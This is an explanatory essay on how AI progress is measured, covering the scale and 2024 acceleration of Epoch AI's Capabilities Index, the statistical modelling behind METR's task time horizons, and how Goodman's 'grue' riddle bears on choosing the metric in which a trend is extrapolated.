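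According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI still treats changes in the slope of the ECI trend as signs of faster or slower progress, an interpretation that Lewis rejects.

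The index summarizes the scores well. The predictions in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* have an average R² of 0.81 among benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 among those with more than 25. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. A single number therefore captures most, but not all, of the differences between models. This evidence supports using one dimension more than it supports any particular spacing along it, because exponentiating the capabilities would leave every prediction unchanged.

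We can learn more about the spacing by comparing the index with quantities outside it. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. They kept the rest for validation and report an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks had lower R² values, with a median of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. Capability also appears to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Fogelson and colleagues take this as a sign that the right scale for capability is logarithmic in compute.

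These results are empirical and not just a convention, because the fit used neither human task times nor compute. They give an ECI point a practical meaning: a one-point gain corresponds to multiplying compute and task length each by a roughly constant factor. They cannot show that equal steps are equally impressive. Anyone who thinks task length itself measures capability can exponentiate the index and get a curve that fits the same data and rises ever faster.

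Readers can also compare a gap with the distance between two models they have used. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them. This makes the numbers easier to picture, but the paper acknowledges that people's intuitions about jumps between models are vague and may also reflect speed and price.

### The acceleration of 2024

The dispute has practical consequences because Epoch AI reports that growth in the best ECI score sped up by about 90% after April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Over three years, the two rates differ by 21 points, or about four doublings of METR's time horizon at 5 points per doubling.

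*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already found a similar break. It fitted a line with one change of slope to the models that set a new record on release, and let the data choose the date of the change. The slope rose 95% in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. But on simulated data with steady progress, the detection method wrongly reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. The paper therefore recommends using the method only to flag cases for further investigation.

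The size of the increase also depends on uncertain scores. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose by 7.2 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then by only 1.5 points over the next 13 months. A trend that started with GPT-4 would show a far slower early pace and a much larger acceleration. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and Epoch AI advises caution with all estimates from before 2023.

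Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to early data and scores their predictions of later data. It then adds one observation to the early data and repeats the process. The main comparison uses forecast errors up to six months ahead. One version of the data fills in values between record-setting models, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

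The report applies this test to the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. The reasoning line started higher and rose about two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, although there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

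The three measures that agree are not independent. The mathematics index uses the same logistic link as the ECI and shares several benchmarks with it. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and use them for training. Epoch AI itself says the acceleration may be weaker in other fields.

### Faster models or sharper benchmarks

Lewis suggests that the benchmarks may account for some of the acceleration. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. He estimates that their slopes average about 1.5 times those of earlier benchmarks. He notes that WeirdML, which shows no acceleration, has a shallow slope, and he suspects a similar change in the tasks behind METR's time horizons. He does not consider this evidence conclusive.

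The fit estimates a slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks do not by themselves produce an acceleration. For example, a rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI corresponds to the same ten-point gain on the combined index as a rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Lewis's explanation works only if the estimated slopes are wrong or the new benchmarks measure something different from the old ones.

Errors in the fitted slopes could explain part of the increase. When Lewis removed the penalty on large parameter values, the newer benchmarks went from 1.5 times as steep as the older ones to about twice as steep. If the penalty had lowered their relative steepness by that much, and all growth since 2024 came from the newer benchmarks, the index would overstate that growth by about a third. Correcting for this would reduce a 90% acceleration to roughly 40%. This is a rough calculation, because slopes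 fitted without a penalty can be too steep.

A change in what the benchmarks measure could explain more of the acceleration. Suppose factual knowledge improves by one unit a year throughout, while multi-step reasoning improves by one unit a year until 2024 and by three afterwards. An index that moved from factual tests to reasoning tests would show the rate of progress roughly tripling. The acceleration would be real, but limited to reasoning.

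The scores of non-reasoning models complicate this account. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But the 6-point figure averages two different periods. The best non-reasoning score rose by 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and then by 10 points to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The early scores are uncertain by several points. Still, if the new benchmarks simply favoured reasoning models, non-reasoning models should not have sped up too. Their improvement could come from better training for all models, including on mathematics and code, or from a distortion that stretches the upper part of the scale for all models.

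Epoch AI could separate these explanations by fitting one index to benchmarks from before 2024 and another to later benchmarks, using models tested on both. If progress really accelerated, both indices should bend at about the same date, whereas an error in joining the benchmarks should appear only in the combined index. Newer models may score near the maximum on the older benchmarks, and older models may score near zero on the newer ones, so the comparison would work best with benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

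Refitting the index with probit, log-log and complementary log-log links would show how much of the 90% acceleration depends on the logistic curve. The shape of the change matters as well as its size, because a new scale cannot remove a sudden break. Researchers could also simulate steady progress measured with benchmarks that become steeper in 2024, and count how often the method produces a 90% acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated benchmarks that got harder at a constant rate, which does not test Lewis's explanation.

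To show how general the acceleration is, which none of these checks would do, researchers would need long series of scores on tasks whose answers are hard to verify automatically. If those scores had stayed on their old trend since 2024, Epoch AI could be right that reasoning models caused the acceleration, and Lewis could also be right that the index makes it look broader than it was.

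## Task length in human time as a capability scale

Unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons are measured in a familiar unit, and time is a ratio scale. But an AI that can do two-hour tasks is not necessarily twice as capable as one that can do one-hour tasks.

### From human times to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 software atomic actions (SWAA), single steps of 1 to 30 seconds such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 are software tasks from HCAST, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench.

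Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings. The AI models then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored automatically as a success or a failure.

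For each AI, METR fits the equation

logit p = a − b·log₂ t

where p is the probability of success and t is the task's length in minutes. The constant b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and for a given b, a higher a means a more capable AI. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight, so that near-duplicates do not dominate the fit. The 50% horizon is the length at which the logit is zero, which is t = 2^(a/b). With a = 4.14 and b = 0.6, for example, the horizon is 120 minutes, and the equation gives a 77% chance of success at 30 minutes and 23% at eight hours.

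A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon describes tasks of that length as a group, and the rate on individual tasks varies. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

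Measured task lengths also depend on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and the AIs' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. Using maintainers' times throughout would shorten the horizons considerably, but it would not change the doubling time if the ratio between the two groups' times were the same for every task.

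### Why the 50% and 80% trends run parallel

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Setting the logit to 1.39 and solving for the length gives

log₂(80% horizon) = a/b − 1.39/b = log₂(50% horizon) − 1.39/b

With b = 0.6, the last term is 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes for the AI in the example. If every AI has the same b, this fraction is the same for all of them, so the 50% and 80% horizon trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic axis and have the same doubling time.

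Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, although the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute calls this agreement a puzzle, because one might expect reliable success to be much harder to achieve. The algebra explains most of it, since the two horizons grow at the same rate if b is constant. METR's standard fit gives each AI its own b, so the trends could have diverged. Their agreement is evidence that b has not drifted much over the years, but it is not a second, independent measurement of growth. Thomas Kwa similarly notes in a January 2026 piece for METR that a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so improving on hard tasks near an AI's 20% horizon can shorten its 80% horizon.

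Estimating a separate slope for each AI also adds noise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, compares fits by how well they predict results on each family of tasks when that family is left out. A single slope for all AIs predicted best. The choice matters most for AIs whose horizons are near the length of the longest tasks in the suite, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026. With its own slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten. With the shared slope, the horizons are about 8.4 hours and 1.6 hours, a ratio of about five.

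The 80% horizon also depends on whether the forecaster uses success on a typical task or average success across tasks. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an AI can have an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty at a length where its average success rate is below 80%. In a comment on Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a statistician who works with METR agreed that averaging across tasks, which Moss calls the marginal approach, is correct for the 80% horizon.

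### A curve between human time and difficulty

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. With b = 0.6, the odds fall by 45% whether the length goes from 10 seconds to 20 or from 5 hours to 10. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs by fitting

logit p = a − b·f(log₂ t)

Here f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that never falls and is made of joined pieces. It converts human time into difficulty for an AI, and all the AIs share f and b. METR's equation with a shared slope is the special case in which f is a straight line.

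They also fitted a fuller version, in which individual tasks and families of tasks can be harder or easier than their length implies. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, and this version accounts for that. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the fits by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each model to four groups and predicting the fifth. They used four scores, two that measure overall prediction error and two that depend only on the estimated horizons near the 50% and 80% levels. Applying each score with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons. Both spline versions scored better on all 12 than the shared-slope logistic fit, which had scored better than METR's standard method on 11. Much of the improvement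 came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the uncertainty was too large to distinguish the methods.

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, longer tasks are only slightly harder for AIs than shorter ones.

Suppose that difficulty rises by 0.1 units per doubling of task length in the flat stretch and by one unit per doubling elsewhere, and that an AI developer's models gain two units of ability a year. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours each take 3.3 doublings, so the two advances cover the same distance on a logarithmic axis. The first is within the flat stretch, so it requires only 0.33 units of ability and takes two months, while the second requires 3.3 units and takes 20 months.

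The flat stretch also makes horizons within it hard to estimate. In the same example, misjudging an AI's ability by 0.1 units would change its horizon by a factor of two inside the stretch and by 7% outside it. For six AIs in this range, the spline fits changed the 50% horizon substantially, in some cases to a value outside METR's 95% interval.

METR's plot nevertheless holds up surprisingly well under this correction. In METR's equation, the logarithm of the horizon is a/b. With a curved f, a/b is an ability on the difficulty scale, and converting it into minutes requires inverting f. Nguyen and Fithian skipped the conversion and plotted the abilities from their fuller model, choosing the unit and zero point to match METR's log horizons as closely as possible. The abilities matched with an R² of 0.996, visibly more closely than their own re-estimated horizons did.

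Nguyen and Fithian explain that an AI's ability estimate depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only part of the suite. A straight line therefore approximates f well enough to estimate ability, although it gives the wrong task lengths between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that if f is curved, METR's numbers are still valuable measures of ability but are not really time horizons.

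On this reading, equal distances on METR's axis represent equal gains only in the sense that each step adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task in the suite. The evidence for that covers only software tasks of up to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why f should stay straight for longer tasks, and a forecaster who assumes a straight line would not notice if f bent. Outside METR's suite, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and AI success. METR's Kwa says he still does not know why, since price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours.

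### Whether log time builds in the exponential

Some critics think the method produces the exponential growth. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, argues that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from fitting a logistic curve to log time. The post recovers the trend from each AI's overall accuracy and one assumed fixed slope, ignoring which tasks the AI solved. It also notes that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models advanced during 2025.

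A METR employee replied in the comments that the logistic curve does not cause the exponential trend, because even a crude straight-line fit of success against log task length produces one. The employee attributed the trend instead to the roughly even spread of METR's task lengths on a logarithmic scale and the roughly steady rise in the AIs' raw scores.

Lewis, the critic of capability scales, found the same relation in METR's data. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of raw score, and a plot of raw scores against time looks much like the plot of log horizons. The size of this step follows from the suite's range of one second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings and an AI solved every task up to its horizon and none beyond, each doubling would add 100/16.7, or 6.0, points.

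The table compares invented raw scores for four such AIs on two suites to show how much of the trend depends on that spacing.

| Horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, tasks evenly spaced in doublings from 1 second to 30 hours | 71% | 77% | 83% | 89% |
| Score, tasks evenly spaced in minutes up to 30 hours | 3% | 7% | 13% | 27% |

The raw scores rise steadily on one suite and accelerate on the other, but the horizons are the same on both. So the spacing of the tasks determines how the raw score rises over time. Exponential growth in the horizon, however, is a finding about the AIs and the human times. As another commenter on *How to game the METR plot* observed, the method determines roughly how much the horizon grows when an AI solves one more task, but not when an AI will solve it.

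Lewis's deeper objection is that the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty for them, and that a less able person may take a constant multiple of a more able person's time. Research supports this, finding that the times people take to answer test questions are typically close to lognormal. If difficulty is the logarithm of human time, steady gains in ability produce exponential gains in the horizon. The exponential trend would then come from how people complete tasks, and AI progress could be linear.

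Lewis also shows that if hours were units of capability, one version update would count as a greater advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The increase was 426 minutes, which is more than the 293 reached by Opus 4.5. Uncertainty in the two estimates could explain part of this result, but he finds similar results for older models with narrower uncertainty intervals.

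A METR staff member accepted part of this in the same comment thread, writing that everyday experience also suggests an exponential relation between a task's complexity and the time it takes, because each task consists of several less complex ones. Buying groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. The staff member denied that this relation makes the result automatic. Many benchmarks cover a much narrower range of human times than METR's, and in some, human time correlates poorly with difficulty for AIs.

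The reply also explains why an AI with twice the horizon need not feel twice as good. The user steps in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because the AI has written more code and fails in more complicated ways. The METR employee guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up work on much longer tasks by a factor of only about 1.2.

Predicting when AIs will complete 167-hour tasks doesn't require resolving this dispute, because relabelling the axis doesn't change the predicted date. The dispute does matter for judging whether growth is fast or slow, and for inferring how useful an AI will be once it can complete those tasks.

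### Where the short tasks meet the long ones

Each SWAA task is a single step, while most HCAST tasks require an AI to plan, use tools and correct mistakes. Kwa and colleagues noted a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two collections, around one minute. Joining them gave METR a scale long enough to include GPT-2, but METR has to fit a single curve to both collections.

Across the joined suite, task length accounts for 83% of the variance in average success. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* repeated the calculation without the short SWAA tasks and got 51%. A METR employee replied that any real relation explains less variance over a narrower range of lengths. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain none of the variance. The slope is more informative because narrowing the range does not shrink it. Average success falls by 7.2 percentage points per doubling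 of length with SWAA and by 7.6 points without it, so the relation does not depend on the short tasks.

Lewis also suspects that an AI developer's steady progress could look like acceleration as its models move from SWAA to HCAST tasks. If an HCAST task requires n atomic actions in a row, its success rate is roughly the atomic success rate to the power n, so a small gain in ability should raise HCAST scores more sharply than SWAA scores. Lewis points out that the leading models moved from SWAA to HCAST at about the time when growth appeared to accelerate.

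Results on short tasks can strongly affect estimates of long horizons. In one of METR's tests, Barry edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

This odd result comes from how the likelihood penalizes failures on short tasks. If the curve gives a very short task a 99.9% chance of success and the AI fails, that failure adds −ln(0.001), or 6.9, to the misfit, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. A shallower curve reduces these penalties, so it fits better. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve, so the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

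Lewis attributes the effect to different slopes in SWAA and HCAST. But dropping SWAA changes METR's horizons by less than 10%, which suggests that failures on HCAST tasks of 1 to 15 minutes contribute more. Many of those tasks fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found shorter tasks almost as hard as longer ones, a pattern that a straight line in log time cannot represent.

### Errors per step and constant hazard

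A simple mechanism can make the horizon grow exponentially without any special role for log time. Suppose each of a task's n steps carries an independent probability ε of a fatal error. As with the 100-token answers, the chance of success q is then (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn) when ε is small. Solving for n gives

n ≈ −ln(q)/ε

At q = 0.5, an error rate of 1% per step gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and an error rate of 0.5% gives about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate falls by the same fraction every year and each step takes people about the same time, the horizon grows exponentially in hours.

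Only errors that the AI fails to repair count towards ε. Kwa and colleagues sorted the failures of two models by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by o1. Some of the growth in horizons may therefore come from better recovery rather than fewer mistakes.

Toby Ord has proposed a continuous version of this model, in which an AI has the same risk of failure in every minute of human task time (a constant hazard). Its probability of success then falls exponentially with task length t, as p = 2^(−t/h), where the half-life h equals the 50% horizon. The next table compares constant hazard with the logistic curve from the earlier example, for an AI with a two-hour horizon.

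| Task length | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, b = 0.6 | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |
| Constant hazard | 96% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |

Under constant hazard, the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. This again produces parallel trends, but the 50% horizon is only 3.1 times the 80% horizon, compared with the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues measured. The gap between constant hazard and the logistic curve grows at higher reliability. The AI in the table would have a 99% horizon of 104 seconds under constant hazard and 36 seconds under the logistic curve. METR cannot tell which figure is closer to the true value because, according to METR's Kwa, measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

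The measured ratio is compatible with constant hazard within each task, because METR's curve pools tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an AI has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 61% at 30 minutes and 35% at 8 hours, a much gentler decline than in the table. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, which suggests this kind of mixture.

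Ududec makes a weaker assumption than independent, equally likely errors. He writes the success rate as the product of the probabilities of doing each step well enough, given the steps before it. The negative logarithm of the success rate is then a sum over the steps, which he assumes grows as a power of task length. An exponent of 1 gives a constant hazard. With an exponent below 1, each further step adds less risk, and the 80% horizon is a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon than under constant hazard. If the exponent is the same for all AIs, so is this fraction, which would explain the parallel trends without the logistic curve.

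His version removed a pattern that METR's equation does not explain, in which groups of AIs tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. A similar pattern among groups of tasks remained, so the model still omits something about the tasks. METR also tried a Weibull survival curve, which has the same power-law form, and found that it predicted left-out tasks about as well as the logistic. The available data therefore do not favour either mechanism, although the two mechanisms imply very different success rates on tasks much longer than the horizon.

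### How far modelling choices move the number

Until March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then examined other reasonable analysis choices, with the following results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12.0 hours |
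| One slope for all AIs | about 8.4 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Standard fit, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours |

Opus 4.6 did worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of RE-Bench tasks, which involve a kind of optimisation the model is generally good at. Barry reads the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter. He found no sign of memorised answers, and Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on the public tasks.

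The noise correction deals with errors in the human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Tasks listed as the longest are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, which inflates the longest horizons. Barry added artificial noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated that relation beyond the data to zero noise. He warns that the result is very uncertain and that the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% reduction.

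It would help to time more people on long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in the enlarged suite of 228 tasks, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite.

Barry considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, often a factor of two in each direction. METR first published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling similar tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

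Kwa argues in his note that the growth rate is much more reliable than any single horizon estimate, because the human times span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the times for the longest tasks by a factor of two but got the shortest right, the true span would be 12.3 doublings, and the doubling time would be 8% longer. The argument is weaker for recent growth, because going from one hour to 12 hours takes only 3.6 doublings. The same error would reduce that to 2.6 and make the doubling time 39% longer. Most of the longer tasks lack timed attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025, a warning Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

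## Position-dependent metrics and ordinary calculated ones

A logarithm can turn a curve into a straight line, so a sceptic may suspect that every straight trend depends on a convenient choice of metric. It is always easy to build another metric that fits the same history but predicts something else. The reasons for rejecting such metrics help to explain why log compute is different.

Suppose D counts the doublings of some capability since a starting date, and D has risen by 3 a year. We can invent a second metric, G, that equals D until a future date T and D + 2(t − T) afterwards, where t is the date in years.

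All measurements so far come from before T, so D and G have the same values, and both have risen by 3 a year. One forecaster extends the line in D and another extends the one in G. The second forecaster expects G to keep rising by 3 a year after T, but 2 of those 3 will come from the definition of G, so the forecast implies only one real doubling a year. In the table, today is year 3 and T is year 4.

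| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, from the line in D | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| G, from the line in G | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| D, from the line in G | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

By year 6 the two forecasts of D differ by four doublings, a factor of 16 in capability.

No amount of past data can help to choose between D and G, because they agree on every past measurement. By contrast, a line in raw benchmark scores and a line in logits fit the past slightly differently, so enough data could favour one of them.

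G also differs from a logarithm because it depends on the test date as well as on D. A logarithm gives equal values of D equal results, but after T, two systems with the same D tested a year apart have values of G that differ by 2. A slightly worse system can get a higher G because it was tested later, so G is not a monotone transformation of D.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for ordinary words in 1946 and developed it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). David Hume had argued two centuries earlier that past regularities don't guarantee future ones. Goodman accepted this and asked why people generalise from some descriptions of the past but not from others that fit it equally well.

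Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a future time T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If these emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green, they should also support the claim that all emeralds are grue. But the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after T will be blue.

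An obvious objection to grue is that its definition mentions a date. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who was trying to build a formal logic of induction, made a version of this objection in 1947. He distinguished purely qualitative properties, such as being blue, from purely positional ones, which only pick out a particular thing or position. He suggested that people can generalise from qualitative properties but not from positional ones, and left mixtures for further study. Grue is a mixture of colours and a date, and G of a measurement and a date.

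Goodman answered that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Something is "bleen" if it is examined before T and is blue, or is not examined before T and is green. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would need a date to define green, as "grue if examined before T, and otherwise bleen". Likewise, someone who started from G would define D as G before T and G − 2(t − T) afterwards.

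*How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* (Norton, 2006) argues that the symmetry between the two vocabularies is the only new part of the riddle. People already knew that a pattern can continue in many ways. The symmetry seems to establish the stronger claim that no theory of induction could favour green, because any formal feature of green has a counterpart for grue.

### Replies to the riddle

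Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have generalised successfully with "green" many times but have no such record with "grue". The same reasoning favours logarithms over G. But entrenchment would count against every new metric, good or bad, including METR's time horizon, which had no record when METR introduced it in 2025. It also doesn't explain why the familiar terms have worked.

W. V. Quine appealed to natural kinds, arguing that green emeralds resemble one another in a way that grue emeralds do not. People's sense of resemblance may have come from natural selection, because creatures that grouped things badly made worse predictions. This is a plausible reason to trust colour words, but it gives less support to any capability index, since human evolution did not prepare people to judge whether two gains in log-odds are alike.

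In 1960, Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein discussed whether someone could apply "grue" without knowing the date. Richard Swinburne later used a similar idea to separate qualitative terms from "locational" ones. A person who has lost track of the date can see that an emerald is green but cannot tell whether it is grue. Similarly, a record of an AI system's answers is enough to calculate D, but calculating G also requires the date of the test.

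Goodman thought that such replies assume what they are meant to prove. A defender of grue could insist that some people see grue directly and need a calendar to recognise green. That is logically possible, but no real instrument works that way. The reply therefore relies on a fact about instruments, which is a good basis for choosing a metric.

Frank Jackson developed another reply in 1975. An emerald examined yesterday would still have been green if nobody had examined it before T, but it would not have been grue, because an emerald that nobody examines before T has to be blue to count as grue. The examined emeralds are grue only because someone examined them before T, so their being grue is poor evidence that unexamined emeralds are grue too.

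A defender of grue can equally claim that the emerald would have stayed grue and so would not have been green. In *Counterfactuals and Grue*, Warren (2021) considers two ways of understanding this challenge and argues that both fail, for different reasons.

Developers can run something close to this thought experiment with AI systems, because they can store a model unchanged. Suppose a developer tests a model just before T, stores it, and repeats the test a year later with the same questions and settings. Apart from random variation, the answers don't change, so D doesn't either, but G has risen by 2. Anyone who treats G as a measure of ability has to say that the stored model improved.

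In a similar comparison, Norton imagines emeralds carved as left or right hands, and defines "reft-handed" as right-handed for those examined before T and left-handed for the rest. A glove that fits one right-handed emerald fits all of them, but a glove that fits a reft-handed emerald examined before T doesn't fit one examined after T. The glove test therefore reveals a physical difference between the two properties that isn't apparent from their definitions.

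He holds that there is no universal rule of induction, and that facts about a particular subject have to justify each generalisation. For green and grue, he says, the relevant fact is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour. For D, the relevant facts would be about what drives the capability, such as spending and research. If forecasters expect none of these drivers to change at T, they have no reason to expect steady growth in G.

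Someone might try to restore the symmetry by redefining everything else too. Norton answers with an old puzzle in which all lengths and durations double overnight and all masses halve. Ignoring gravity, no experiment could detect the change. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz would now reflect light at 275 terahertz, which used to be infrared, but clocks would also run at half speed, so every instrument would still show green. He concludes that the two descriptions almost certainly describe the same world in different units.

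Likewise, if a forecaster switches to G and also expects it to rise by 5 a year after T, the forecast for D is still 3 a year. The forecasts conflict only when the forecaster changes the metric but keeps the old slope.

Norton thinks the riddle does defeat one simple theory of induction, in which "some As are B" supports "all As are B" whatever A and B are. The equivalent rule for trends is that any metric that has followed a straight line will keep following it. That rule cannot be right, because it produces both of the conflicting forecasts in the table.

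### Why simplicity doesn't settle the choice

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* explains that judgements of simplicity based on a hypothesis's wording can reverse when the language changes. This weakens the defence forecasters often give for a straight line, that it is the simplest curve that fits. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green", and someone who speaks of grue and bleen instead of green and blue would have to mention a date to state the green hypothesis.

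*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) describes a general version of the trick. A theory's defender can always invent a quantity Ξ that is zero exactly when all the theory's equations hold, and then write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. Trend forecasters could do the same by defining a metric as D minus any curve. If the curve fits the past, the new metric is zero throughout that period.

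Curve fitting makes the problem concrete, and Priest (1976), in *Gruesome Simplicity*, is an early discussion of it. *On the role of simplicity in science* (2014) notes that a high-degree polynomial stops looking complicated after a suitable change of variables. Suppose a forecaster has measured D once a year, in years 0 to 3, and defines

W = D + t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)/8

The added term is zero in each of those years, so W has the same four values as D and also rises by 3 a year. Extending its line gives 12 in year 4 and 15 in year 5. The added term is 3 in year 4 and 15 in year 5, so D would be 9 and then 0. The forecast therefore implies that progress stops for a year and then all nine doublings disappear, although W is defined by a single smooth formula with no switch at any date.

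Counting adjustable numbers does not rule out this forecast, because a straight line has two, its slope and its starting height, whether the axis shows D, G or W. The Akaike information criterion, a common statistical score, combines a measure of fit with a penalty for each adjustable number. It gives all three lines the same score because they fit the same values equally well.

Scott De Vito objected in 1997 that the parameter count depends on the description. Straight lines in D become bent lines when rewritten in G, and a bent line seems to need more numbers to describe it. Malcolm Forster replied in 1999 that the quantity behind Akaike's penalty does not depend on language. The example supports his reply, because the definition of G fixes the date and size of the bend, leaving only the slope and height to adjust. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* claims a similar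 advantage for the minimum message length method, whose results do not change when the statistician relabels the parameters one-to-one.

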